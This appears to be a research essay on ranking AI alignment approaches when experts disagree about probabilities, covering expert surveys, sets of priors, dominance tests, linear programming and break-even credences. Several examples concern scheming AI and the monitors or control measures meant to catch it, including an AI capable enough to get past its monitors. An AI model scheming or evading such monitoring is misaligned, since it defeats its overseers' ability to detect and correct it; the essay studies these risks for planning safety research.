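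In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about research areas instead. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only areas they knew, using five-point scales for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

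The ratings varied most for verifiable and robust AI architectures, with an average variance of 2.80 across the two scales. Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability that takes neural networks apart, was second (2.56), and datacentre security was third (2.21). Ratings spread evenly over the five options would have a variance of 2, so the ratings in these areas leaned towards the extremes. The variance was only 0.47 for monitoring AI agents and 0.44 for validating and applying interpretability methods. These experts therefore seemed to agree that testing interpretability methods is worthwhile, but they disagreed about one of the main ways to develop them.

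This is a reason to use wider ranges for interpretability's premises than for the monitoring part of AI control, but not a strong one. At most seven people rated feature and circuit analysis, and one or two more raters could have changed the result. The importance ratings also assume that the research succeeds, so an expert could give an area the top mark while thinking its premises are almost certainly false.

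The best recent numbers are on the speed of AI progress. The median respondent in February 2026 gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while the rest leaned towards spending less. These dates correlated only weakly with overall risk estimates (−0.25), so someone looking only at the risk estimates would have missed most of this difference.

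In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates isolate a premise close to Dung and Mai's capability growth, but they don't show how well any particular approach would work at either speed.

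There seems to be no published survey of how likely experts think it is that honest arguments win debates, or that dangerous behaviours have stable internal representations. Anyone who wants probability ranges for such premises will probably have to collect them, and should ask each approach's critics as well as its supporters.

### Order constraints

People who can't agree on numbers may still agree that one premise is more likely than another. For example, the premise that people can judge small subclaims should be at least as likely as the premise that they can judge whole answers. The compiler can then include every prior consistent with that order. This rule needs no survey and includes the credences of everyone who accepts the comparison, however high or low.

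An order constraint can merely restate the ranking. For A and C, "X is likelier than Z" means that A is more likely to work than C, so anyone who disputes the ranking will also dispute the constraint. Order constraints are more useful when people have reasons for them that don't involve the approaches.

They also work badly for approaches with several premises. Suppose one approach needs P and Q to be true, each with a probability of 0.6, and another needs R and S, each with a probability of 0.5. If the premises are independent, the first approach has a 36% chance of working and the second has a 25% chance. But if they can depend on one another, the probability that P and Q are both true could be as low as 20%, and the probability that R and S are both true could be as high as 50%. The probabilities of the individual premises therefore don't settle which approach is better unless the set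 of priors also limits how the premises depend on one another.

### Limits on dependence

Without such limits, even narrow ranges for the individual premises can allow almost any probability that an approach works. If each of the 17 premises listed earlier for debate has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all are true could be anything from 0 to 0.9. The earlier figure of 17% holds only if the premises are independent, but some of them would probably fail together.

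The compiler can ask experts how likely premise Y is if premise X is true. If X has a probability of 0.8 and their answers run from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of both is between 0.48 and 0.72. This becomes impractical with many premises, because there are too many combinations to ask about.

A simpler method is to identify a common cause and treat the premises as independent once it is known. Suppose two premises each have a probability of 0.9 if AI progress is slow and 0.5 if it is rapid, and the two speeds are equally likely. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.7, and the probability that both are true is 0.53, compared with 0.49 if they were independent. The method needs only a few numbers, but it misses any dependence that has a different cause.

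Field's results show which credences tend to go together. Respondents who believe that future AIs will be tools also tend to believe that people can turn them off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. A second group expects AIs to develop drives of their own and worries more about catastrophe. These are correlations between people, and each person could still treat the claims as independent, so the results are not direct evidence of dependence. A compiler could still use them to give less attention to combinations of credences that almost nobody holds, such as being sure that AIs will be tools and equally sure that nobody could turn them off.

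AI systems might eventually make it practical to ask forecasters about many combinations of variables. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters did only slightly better than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that it would be crazy to ask people about all 1,024 combinations of ten variables, but that asking an AI about all of them might cost only a little more.

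However, Alexander also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Choosing between approaches is harder still, because it requires knowing whether a choice would *cause* a premise to be false. Nobody can score forecasts about most alignment premises, so a good record on other questions may not carry over.

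### A base prior with a margin of error

The compiler can also start from one carefully chosen prior and allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Each prior in the set then has the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

where ε is the margin of error. If the base prior gives a premise a probability of *p*, the set allows anything from (1 − ε)*p* to (1 − ε)*p* + ε. With Ines's prior as the base and a margin of 0.1, X can be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82. A stays ahead of C until the margin reaches about 0.29, because Ines gives A a large lead.

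The margin is a single number that readers can easily understand and change. Because it applies to the whole prior, it also covers mistakes about dependence. But people who reject the base prior may not accept a small margin around it. Tom gives X a credence of 0.3, and a set built around Ines's prior includes that value only if the margin is at least 0.625. A single margin also treats every premise as equally uncertain, even if one has years of experiments behind it and another has none.

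### Sets that widen with the stakes

None of these rules determines how large the set of priors should be. A reader could build several sets, each inside the next, and require a ranking to hold over a larger set when a mistake would do more harm. For a small grant that a funder can stop after a year, the middle half of expert answers might be enough. Before ending a research programme, the funder might use the full range. A company that is about to rely on an approach to prevent a catastrophe could extend that range to include some views that no surveyed expert holds.

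This makes it easy to report how robust each ranking is, since readers can see the largest set of priors over which it holds. But fewer pairs of approaches can be ranked over larger sets, so the method gives the least guidance when the most is at stake. Leaving approaches unranked may be right if the decision can wait for more evidence, but otherwise the company still has to choose one. Critics could also object that high stakes don't make an unusual prior more likely to be right. It is included because a mistake would do more harm, so the schedule for widening the set depends on someone's attitude to risk as well as on the evidence.

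### Looking beyond current expert opinion

Ranges from surveys are useful only if they usually contain the truth, and for AI progress they often haven't. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

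Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. In 2025 Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. A set of priors that included only values close to the typical forecast would have excluded what happened.

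This is a good reason to include priors with faster progress than most experts expect. They affect the comparison because, in Dung and Mai's table, capability growth is a failure mode for debate and RLHF but not for representation engineering or iterated amplification. A ranking that put debate above iterated amplification would need to hold under these faster priors too.

The case for extending the set beyond expert opinion is less clear for other premises. Experts who underestimated mathematics scores may still have good judgement about whether neural networks have stable representations. Forecasters were also right about some things, such as AI having little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd attributes part of the error to uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and says that forecasts made after correcting for this were more accurate. Other experts may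 have already made the same correction, and extending their current range would then correct for the same error twice.

Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, where methods that work in other fields seem to fail, but reports that some experts see no problem. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. A forecast like that should be wrong one time in 20, so a single miss proves little, but a long run of misses in the same direction is harder to explain as bad luck. The compiler could therefore extend the range towards faster progress and keep the other premises unchanged until they have a similar record.

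### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some people think probabilities like these are too unreliable to use. The essay *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that many machine learning researchers don't treat extinction from AI as a real possibility, and that naming a probability in a survey is weak evidence that they do, because someone can answer "5%" without ever having seriously considered the question.

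Kestin and Soares provide some evidence that such numbers change easily. They questioned 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spent 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction and then discussed counterarguments with Kestin. The median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and ten experts is very few, but the result suggests that newcomers' numbers are the least stable, though it doesn't show that experts' numbers are accurate.

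Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint about the AI Impacts survey. Critics say that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from the harm AI already does, including discrimination and loss of privacy. This objection is about priorities and would apply even if the survey's estimates were accurate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues that misunderstandings have made its methods look less robust and credible than they are. Better methods can establish what researchers believe, but those beliefs could still be wrong.

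People can defend using probability estimates without claiming that the estimates are accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability of catastrophe but still considers expert estimates an important input to decisions. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement, because a funder who backs control over interpretability, with costs and benefits equal, is acting as if control were more likely to work. Stating a range at least lets others see and dispute that assumption.

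Much of the dispute is about how wide the set of reasonable priors should be. If a sceptic thinks the evidence can't narrow a probability beyond a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the set can include that whole range. A sceptic who rejects every number can include every prior and rely on subset dominance, or add order constraints that seem safe. The drawback is that most pairs of approaches will be incomparable, though the sceptic would probably consider that the right result.

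A stronger objection is that the limits of a set of priors are also precise numbers. If nobody can defend a credence of exactly 0.4, a lower limit of exactly 0.3 seems just as hard to defend. The compiler can't remove this problem but can check whether it matters. If A beats C when the credence in X is 0.3 and still does at 0.2, nobody needs to defend the exact limit. If A no longer beats C at 0.29, readers should treat the two approaches as incomparable.

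## Testing dominance over a whole set of priors

After fixing the set of priors, the compiler compares each pair of approaches across the whole set. Nobody can check the priors one at a time, because even a single range such as 0.3 to 0.8 contains infinitely many credences. For most sets, however, a computer can find the prior that is least favourable to one approach in the pair. If that approach still wins under this prior, it wins under every other prior in the set.

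### Three tests for a pair of approaches

The most demanding tests compare A and B either in every combination of true and false premises or over their full ranges of expected values. A *pointwise dominates* B if A is at least as good in every combination and better in at least one. This test needs no probabilities, and A passes it whenever the subset theorem applies.

To test for *interval dominance*, the compiler works out each approach's lowest and highest expected value across the set of priors. Approach A interval-dominates approach B if A's lowest value is above B's highest. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, calls this a very strong condition that leaves many pairs unranked.

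The third test is whether A has a higher expected value than B under every prior in the set:

minimum over the set of [EV(A) − EV(B)] > 0

This is slightly stricter than the definition of dominance given earlier, which allows A to tie with B under some priors as long as A does better under at least one. Troffaes uses the strict version, but first removes any option that another option pointwise dominates. The two versions can give different results only when the minimum is exactly zero.

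The third test is the easiest to pass. If A interval-dominates B, it also has the higher expected value under every prior. If A pointwise dominates B, it does at least as well as B under every prior, though it may tie under some. But an approach can pass either of the first two tests and fail the other.

### Six options and a coin

Troffaes illustrates the differences with a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. Each of six options has one payoff for heads and another for tails. The coin could stand for any premise with that range of credences, and the options could stand for alignment approaches whose value depends on whether that premise is true.

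| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Pointwise dominance rules out nothing, because no option is at least as good as another on both sides of the coin. Interval dominance rules out option 4, because its expected value is at most 2.30 across the set of priors, while option 5's is always 2.35. Option 5 doesn't pointwise dominate option 4, though, because option 4 is better on tails.

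The third test also rules out option 6. Option 1 yields 0.1 less than option 6 on heads and 0.3 more on tails, so if *p* is the probability of heads, its expected value is higher by 0.3 − 0.4*p*. That lead shrinks as heads becomes more likely, but is still 0.02 at 70%. Interval dominance does not show this because the two options have almost the same range of expected values. The four remaining options are called *maximal*, meaning no other option beats any of them under every prior.

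### Rules for choosing from the whole list

The three tests compare two options at a time. *E-admissibility* (E for expectation) compares all the options at once and keeps one only if at least one prior in the set makes it best or joint best. Option 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 40%, option 3 between 40% and about 67%, and option 1 above that. Option 5 is never best, because at every probability of heads at least one other option is worth 2.40 or more.

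Yet no single option beats option 5 under every prior. Option 2 is worse than option 5 when the probability of heads is above about 41%, and option 3 is worse when it is below 35%. Option 5 is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. It would be E-admissible if only one of options 2 and 3 were available, but not when both are. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues stress in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that E-admissibility can't be reduced to pairwise comparisons for this reason. Adding a new approach to a comparison can rule out an old one that the new approach doesn't dominate.

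Troffaes gives a reason for dropping option 5. Choosing option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 with a probability of 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 2.35 for option 5. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, has a similar case with three possible states, where one decision pays 3, 0 and 0. No other single decision pointwise dominates it, but a mixture of three others has expected payoffs of 3.05, 0.06 and 0.06.

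This argument is weaker for alignment approaches. A company that can use only one approach probably won't want to pick it by lottery. A funder can split a budget, but 20% of the money may not buy 20% of an approach's value. If mixing isn't possible, an approach like option 5 is a reasonable hedge, and the compiler should keep it on the list.

*Γ-maximin* picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value over the set of priors, Γ. In the coin example, it picks option 5, which is not E-admissible.

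| Test or rule | Options left |
|---|---|
| Pointwise dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Higher expected value under every prior | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Γ-maximin | 5 |

Γ-maximin nearly always selects a single option, even when people know nothing about the probabilities, so its choice is little indication of how much they agree. New evidence can also make it switch to an option it had rejected. If the probability of heads were narrowed to between 50% and 60%, Γ-maximin would switch from option 5 to option 3. Interval dominance, the third test and E-admissibility would also leave only option 3, but none of them had ruled it out before.

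Comparing only worst cases can also miss dominance. Schervish and colleagues compare an option worth 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second with an option always worth 0.4. If the set contains every prior that gives the first state a probability above 0.4 and at most 0.75, the first option is better under every prior in the set. But its expected value can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so Γ-maximin, which compares worst-case expected values, treats the two options as equal.

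The third test is the most suitable for ranking approaches when people disagree about probabilities. It ranks A above B exactly when A has the higher expected value under every prior in the set. Interval dominance leaves out some of these rankings, and Γ-maximin adds others. E-admissibility can then shorten the list of remaining approaches. If only two approaches are being compared, E-admissibility rules out nothing more, because it agrees with the third test.

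### Comparing differences instead of ranges

Interval dominance is least useful when approaches share premises. Suppose approach A needs premise X to be true, and approach B needs both X and Y. If credences in X run from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability of Y given X runs from 0.7 to 0.9, A's chance of working is between 0.40 and 0.80, and B's is between 0.28 and 0.72. (The numbers here and in the alignment examples below are invented.)

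These ranges overlap, so A doesn't interval-dominate B. But, as with Ines and Tom, the overlap comes from comparing the two approaches under different priors. Under any one prior, the difference is

EV(A) − EV(B) = p(X) × [1 − p(Y if X is true)]

which is smallest when X has a probability of 0.4 and Y a probability of 0.9. A is therefore ahead by at least 0.04 under every prior, and by as much as 0.24 under some.

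The same calculation helps when the approaches share only some of their premises. If A needs X and Y while B needs X and Z, the difference is p(X) × [p(Y if X is true) − p(Z if X is true)]. People can disagree about how likely X is without affecting which approach wins, as long as nobody gives it a probability of zero. They only have to compare how likely Y and Z are if X is true.

A weaker test compares the lower ends of the two ranges with each other, and then the upper ends. This shortcut can rank options that the third test leaves unranked. In Troffaes's example, option 2 has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum than option 1, but option 1 is better whenever heads has a probability above 50%. In an example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, the shortcut leaves only one of four options, while interval dominance can't rule out any.

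Interval dominance is still a useful first step when there are many approaches. Troffaes notes that it requires two calculations for each approach, while comparing differences requires one for every ordered pair. For seven approaches, that is 14 calculations instead of 42. Any approach that interval dominance rules out would also fail the third test, so discarding it early is safe. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) recommends this for long lists, and adds that an E-admissible approach needs no further checking because it must also be maximal.

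### Finding the least favourable prior

To find the smallest difference between A and B, the compiler can use a linear program. This is a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy certain limits. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of true and false premises. The computer looks for the probabilities that minimise

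Σ p(combination) × [value of A − value of B in that combination]

The probabilities must be non-negative, add up to 1, and together satisfy the limits of the set. For example, if the probability of X must be between 0.3 and 0.8, the combinations in which X is true must have a total probability in that range. A limit on dependence can also take this form, so "Y is at least 60% likely if X is true" becomes p(X and Y) − 0.6 × p(X) ≥ 0.

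If the minimum is above zero, A is better under every prior in the set. Otherwise, the compiler also has to find the maximum. If the minimum is zero, A dominates when the maximum is positive, and the approaches tie when the maximum is also zero. If the minimum is negative, B dominates when the maximum is zero or below, and the approaches are incomparable when the maximum is positive. Two linear programs are therefore enough for any pair.

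This works because limits like the ones above produce a set with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Every prior in the set is a weighted average of the corner priors, and A's lead under that prior is the same weighted average of its leads at the corners. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so if A is ahead at every corner, it is ahead under every prior in the set.

Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information and general ambiguity*, give a small example. There are three possible states, numbered 1 to 3. An expert will say only that the average state number is at most 2 and that state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3. One action pays 6, 3 and 1 in the three states, and the other pays 2, 7 and 4. The first action's lead is therefore 4, −4 and −3. Infinitely many priors fit the expert's statements, but the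 set has only four corners:

| Probability of states 1, 2 and 3 | First action's expected lead |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −4.0 |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | −1.3 |

The lead is positive at two corners and negative at the other two, so the actions are incomparable.

Listing the corners by hand soon becomes impractical. Utkin and Augustin report that a set with *m* states can have as many as *m*! corners. Three premises have eight combinations, so the set could have 40,320 corners. Linear programming software avoids listing the corners, but it still needs one unknown for each combination. Debate's 17 premises require 131,072 unknowns, which is manageable, but 30 premises would require more than a billion. The compiler can usually leave out any premise that neither approach needs, unless it helps to limit the probabilities of the others.

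The software also reports which prior gave the minimum. This is often more useful than a yes or no, because readers can judge whether the case against A is believable. The least favourable prior may be absurd, for example because it gives zero probability to two closely related premises both being true. The compiler can then add a limit that excludes it. To guard against cheating, the compiler should give a reason for the limit that doesn't mention A and rerun every comparison with it.

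Jansen and Rodemann (2026), in *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, set out a similar program for E-admissibility. For each option, it searches for a single prior under which that option is at least as good as all the others. They also propose in their course slides measuring how much of the set of priors supports an E-admissible option. In the coin example, option 3 is best over a range of about 27 percentage points and option 1 over only about three, so lowering the set's upper limit slightly would make option 1 no longer E-admissible.

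E-admissibility also depends on whether the set includes averages of people's priors. Suppose one researcher gives a premise a probability of 0.25 and another gives it 0.75. One approach works only if the premise is true, a second works only if it is false, and a third is worth 0.6 either way. Each researcher expects 0.75 from one of the first two approaches, so neither would choose the third. But the third is best under their average, 0.5. Adding averages can't change whether one approach dominates another, because if A has a higher expected value than B under both researchers' priors, it also does under every average of them.

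### When people agree only on the order

When people agree on which scenarios are more likely but not on numerical probabilities, they can use a simple test that needs no software. It comes from Peter Fishburn, whose *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965) examined how far imprecise information about probabilities can rank a set of strategies.

Suppose everyone agrees that steady AI progress is the most likely of three scenarios, followed by a slowdown and then a sudden jump. A's value minus B's is +3, −2 and +1 in these scenarios, in that order. Fishburn's test is to add up the differences, starting with the most likely scenario, and check that the running total never falls below zero. Here the totals are 3, 1 and 2, so A's expected value is at least as high as B's under every prior consistent with that order.

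A little algebra shows why. If the probabilities are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃, A's expected lead is

3p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ = 3(p₁ − p₂) + 1(p₂ − p₃) + 2p₃

The numbers in front of the brackets and the last p₃ are the running totals, and the order of the probabilities guarantees that none of the quantities they multiply is negative. A's loss in the second scenario can't outweigh its gain in the first, because the first scenario is at least as likely and the gain is larger than the loss.

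The corners of the set lead to the same result. Jansen and Rodemann list them for a ranking of four states. One corner gives the likeliest state a probability of 1, the next splits the probability equally between the top two, the next between the top three, and the last between all four. A's expected lead at each corner is the running total for the states that share the probability, divided by the number of those states. If any running total is negative, B wins under the prior at that corner.

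Checking only the sum of all the differences isn't enough. If the differences are +3, −4 and +2, they add up to +1, but the running total falls to −1 after the second scenario. Someone who thinks the first two scenarios are equally likely and rules out the third would put B ahead by 0.5.

A could still dominate under a stronger ranking. Kmietowicz and Pearman (1984), in *Decision Theory, Strict Ranking of Probabilities, and Statistical Dominance*, extend Fishburn's analysis to strict rankings. For example, suppose everyone agrees that each scenario is at least 20 percentage points more likely than the next. The least favourable prior for A is then 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and A is ahead by 0.2. In *Decision theory, linear partial information and statistical dominance* (1984), they cover any set of linear limits on the probabilities, with rankings as a special case. They also show that ranking options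 by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best option in each state, gives the same weak dominance results as ranking them by payoff.

Fishburn's test requires a ranking of complete scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. "X is more likely than Z" isn't such a ranking, because X and Z could both be true. It means only that "X without Z" is more likely than "Z without X", and doesn't specify how likely it is that both or neither are true. The compiler can still include such a statement as a constraint in the linear program.

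### When nobody knows how the premises depend on each other

When an approach needs several premises, whether it dominates another can depend on how those premises are related. Suppose A needs only X, which has a probability between 0.3 and 0.62, while B needs both Y and Z, which each have a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. If Y and Z are independent, B's chance of working is at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A's is at most 0.62, so B dominates even though it needs more premises.

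A linear program can't impose independence, because averaging two priors in which Y and Z are independent usually produces one in which they are dependent. The compiler can instead find B's lowest lead by checking every combination of the three ranges' endpoints, which takes eight calculations. This works because B's lead changes in a straight line as one credence moves and the others stay fixed, so it is always lowest at one end of that credence's range. The lowest lead is 0.02, where Y and Z are both at 0.8 and X is at 0.62.

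If the compiler doesn't assume independence, B's minimum is lower. Y and Z each fail at most 20% of the time. In the worst case, they never fail together, so one or the other fails 40% of the time and B works only 60% of the time. Under that prior, A can be ahead by 0.02, so B no longer dominates. A doesn't dominate either, so the two are incomparable.

This is an example of the Boole–Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. If Y has a probability of *y* and Z a probability of *z*, then

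max(0, y + z − 1) ≤ p(Y and Z) ≤ min(y, z)

max(y, z) ≤ p(Y or Z) ≤ min(1, y + z)

For *n* premises that must all be true, the lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative. This is why debate's 17 premises, at 0.9 each, had a lower limit of zero in the earlier example.

The second line matters for approaches with alternatives. In the earlier example based on DeepMind's safety case, the two alternatives had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 0.79. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

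The compiler often doesn't need full independence to rank B above A. Z only has to be at least 77.5% likely when Y is true, because 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.62. That threshold lies between the 75% worst case and the 80% that independence would guarantee. Experts may find it easier to judge whether Z meets this threshold than whether the premises are exactly independent. If they agree that learning Y is true wouldn't make Z less likely, B dominates again.

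For many pairs of premises this seems a safe assumption, since things that make one safety premise fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, tend to make others fail too. But for some pairs, evidence for one premise is a reason to doubt the other. For example, AI control might need a system capable enough to do useful research but not capable enough to get past its monitors. For such pairs, the lower bound could be close to the right answer.

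Assuming that premises tend to hold together also raises the estimated chance of success for an approach that needs all of its premises, because failures overlap and leave more cases where everything works. But it lowers the estimate for an approach that needs only one of several alternatives, because if the first fails, the others probably will too. The compiler should therefore state the assumption as a limit on the set of priors and apply it to every approach.

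### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Even when every prior favours A, people might favour it for reasons that contradict one another. The economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrate it with two men who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them has badly misjudged his chances, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

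Two funders of alignment research could similarly agree to back interpretability while making contradictory predictions about its effect on AI progress. One might back it because they expect it to speed up progress and want that. The other might back it because they fear faster progress and don't expect interpretability to cause any.

People in these examples differ in both their values and their beliefs. Dominance over a set of priors assumes that everyone values the outcomes the same way, which rules out the duel. Given shared values, if A is better under every prior, it is also better under any weighted average of them. But people with the same values can still agree for incompatible reasons.

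Suppose approach A monitors both an AI's written reasoning and its internal activity, and works if dangerous plans show up in either one. Lena thinks such plans have a 90% chance of showing up in the written reasoning and a 10% chance of showing up in the internal activity. Omar reverses these numbers. Both treat the two events as independent, so both give A a 91% chance of working. Both give a rival approach, C, a 70% chance, so A dominates C.

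Lena might have good evidence that internal activity reveals very little, and Omar might have equally good evidence against written reasoning. If they shared their evidence and each accepted the other's doubts, both chances would be 0.1 and A would have only a 19% chance of working. A falls behind C once both chances drop below about 0.45. Averaging the two original priors would not reveal this risk, because A would still have a 91% chance of working.

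One reply is that dominance is meant to give a ranking that each person can accept given their own beliefs, not to show that everyone has good reasons. Both Lena and Omar have a reason to choose A today. Similarly, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane want their theory to treat the strict preferences that two people share as robust. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would give weight to unanimity only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. That condition would rule out most dominance results here, since people use the method because they disagree about probabilities.

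The reply seems right if Lena and Omar are deciding what to fund together this week. It is less convincing if someone else treats their agreement as evidence that A will work, or if they have time to talk before deciding. A compiler who reports that A dominates should therefore check where the agreement comes from.

The first step is to multiply A's advantage in each combination of premises by that combination's probability under each prior, which shows where A's lead comes from. Under Lena's prior, nearly all of the lead comes from cases where only the written reasoning reveals the plans, while under Omar's it comes from cases where only the internal activity reveals them. This is more worrying than if the lead came from the same combinations under both priors.

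The compiler then builds a new prior that combines everyone's doubts, giving each premise A needs the lowest credence anyone gave it, and runs the comparison again. A set built from the ranges of people's credences already includes this prior, unless another limit excludes it. A set that keeps each person's answers together doesn't include it, so that set is more likely to produce spurious agreement. If A loses under the new prior, the compiler can report that everyone favours A but for different reasons, and ask them to exchange evidence and give new credences.

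The new prior may be unreasonable. If Lena doubts one method only because she thinks dangerous plans must show up in the other, nobody should combine her doubt with Omar's. The compiler has to ask why each person doubts a method before deciding whether A's lead is spurious. Subset dominance avoids this problem because A's lead over B always comes from cases where A's premises hold and one of B's extra premises fails. People may disagree about how likely those cases are, but combining their doubts can't put B ahead.

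## Finding the credence at which two approaches change places

When two approaches are incomparable and their ranking depends on a single premise, the compiler can calculate the break-even credence, the credence in that premise at which the approaches change places. Everyone on the same side of it agrees on the ranking. If the break-even credence is 40%, for example, someone at 50% and someone at 95% rank the approaches the same way.

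### The break-even formula and its origin in medicine

Suppose approach A is better than approach C by an amount G if premise X is true, and worse by an amount L if X is false. For someone who gives X a credence of *p*,

EV(A) − EV(C) = pG − (1 − p)L

This is zero when

p* = L / (G + L)

and A is better at any credence above p*.

For example, a company might have to choose between monitoring that guards against scheming (A) and better human review of the AI's work (C). The numbers here are invented. If the AI is scheming, A is worth 5 and C is worth 2, so G is 3. If it isn't, A is worth 1 and C is worth 3, so L is 2. The break-even credence that the AI is scheming is 2/5, or 40%, where both approaches have an expected value of 2.6.

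Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies it to clinics in rural Burkina Faso. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the break-even formula with B in place of G and H in place of L. If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 20%.

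The break-even credence depends only on the ratio of G to L. Two people can disagree widely about how bad a catastrophe would be and still get the same break-even credence, if their disagreement scales G and L by the same factor. Even if they agree only that G is between 1.5 and 4 times L, the break-even credence is between 20% and 40%, so anyone whose credence is outside that range knows which approach to choose. If A pointwise dominates C, no credence reverses the ranking.

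Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. One of their examples is a patient who has had a blood clot and might have another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of another clot is 5%, and that a drug prevents 80% of clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Among 100 such patients, the drug prevents four clots and causes two bleeds, so it is worth giving if a clot and a bleed are equally bad. But a doctor who defined the disease as "having another clot" might multiply the four prevented clots by 5% again, get 0.2, and wrongly withhold the drug. People can make the same mistake with scheming if their credence is about a scheming AI *causing a catastrophe*. That credence already allows for the schemers that fail, so discounting the value of control for them would count them twice.

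*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of running a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. Suppose the company could find out for certain whether the AI is scheming, but doing so would lower the value of the outcome by 0.3. The test is worth running if the company's credence in scheming is above 0.3/G, or 10%, and below 1 − 0.3/L, or 85%. A less reliable test would be worth running over a narrower range of credences.

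An informative test can be useless for making a decision. If an exercise test can only move a patient's probability of heart disease to 98% or 76%, and treatment is worthwhile above 50%, the doctor will treat either way. Similarly, research on a premise helps us choose between two approaches only if some possible result would move a credence past the break-even point.

### A map for three approaches

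With three approaches and two uncertain quantities, the break-even points become lines on a map. The example below compares AI control, scalable oversight and interpretability. Its numbers are invented and aren't estimates of how well these approaches work. Let *s* be the share of the total probability of failure that comes from scheming, and let *r* be the credence that people can reliably read a model's internals. One unit of effort removes the following fraction of the total probability of failure:

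- Control removes 0.4*s*, because it prevents 40% of the failures from scheming and no others.
- Scalable oversight removes 0.3(1 − *s*), because it prevents 30% of the other failures.
- Interpretability removes 0.3*r*, because it prevents 30% of all failures if people can read the model's internals, and none if they can't.

For control and oversight, G is 0.4 and L is 0.3, so the break-even point is 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. Control beats oversight when scheming accounts for more than about 43% of the probability of failure.

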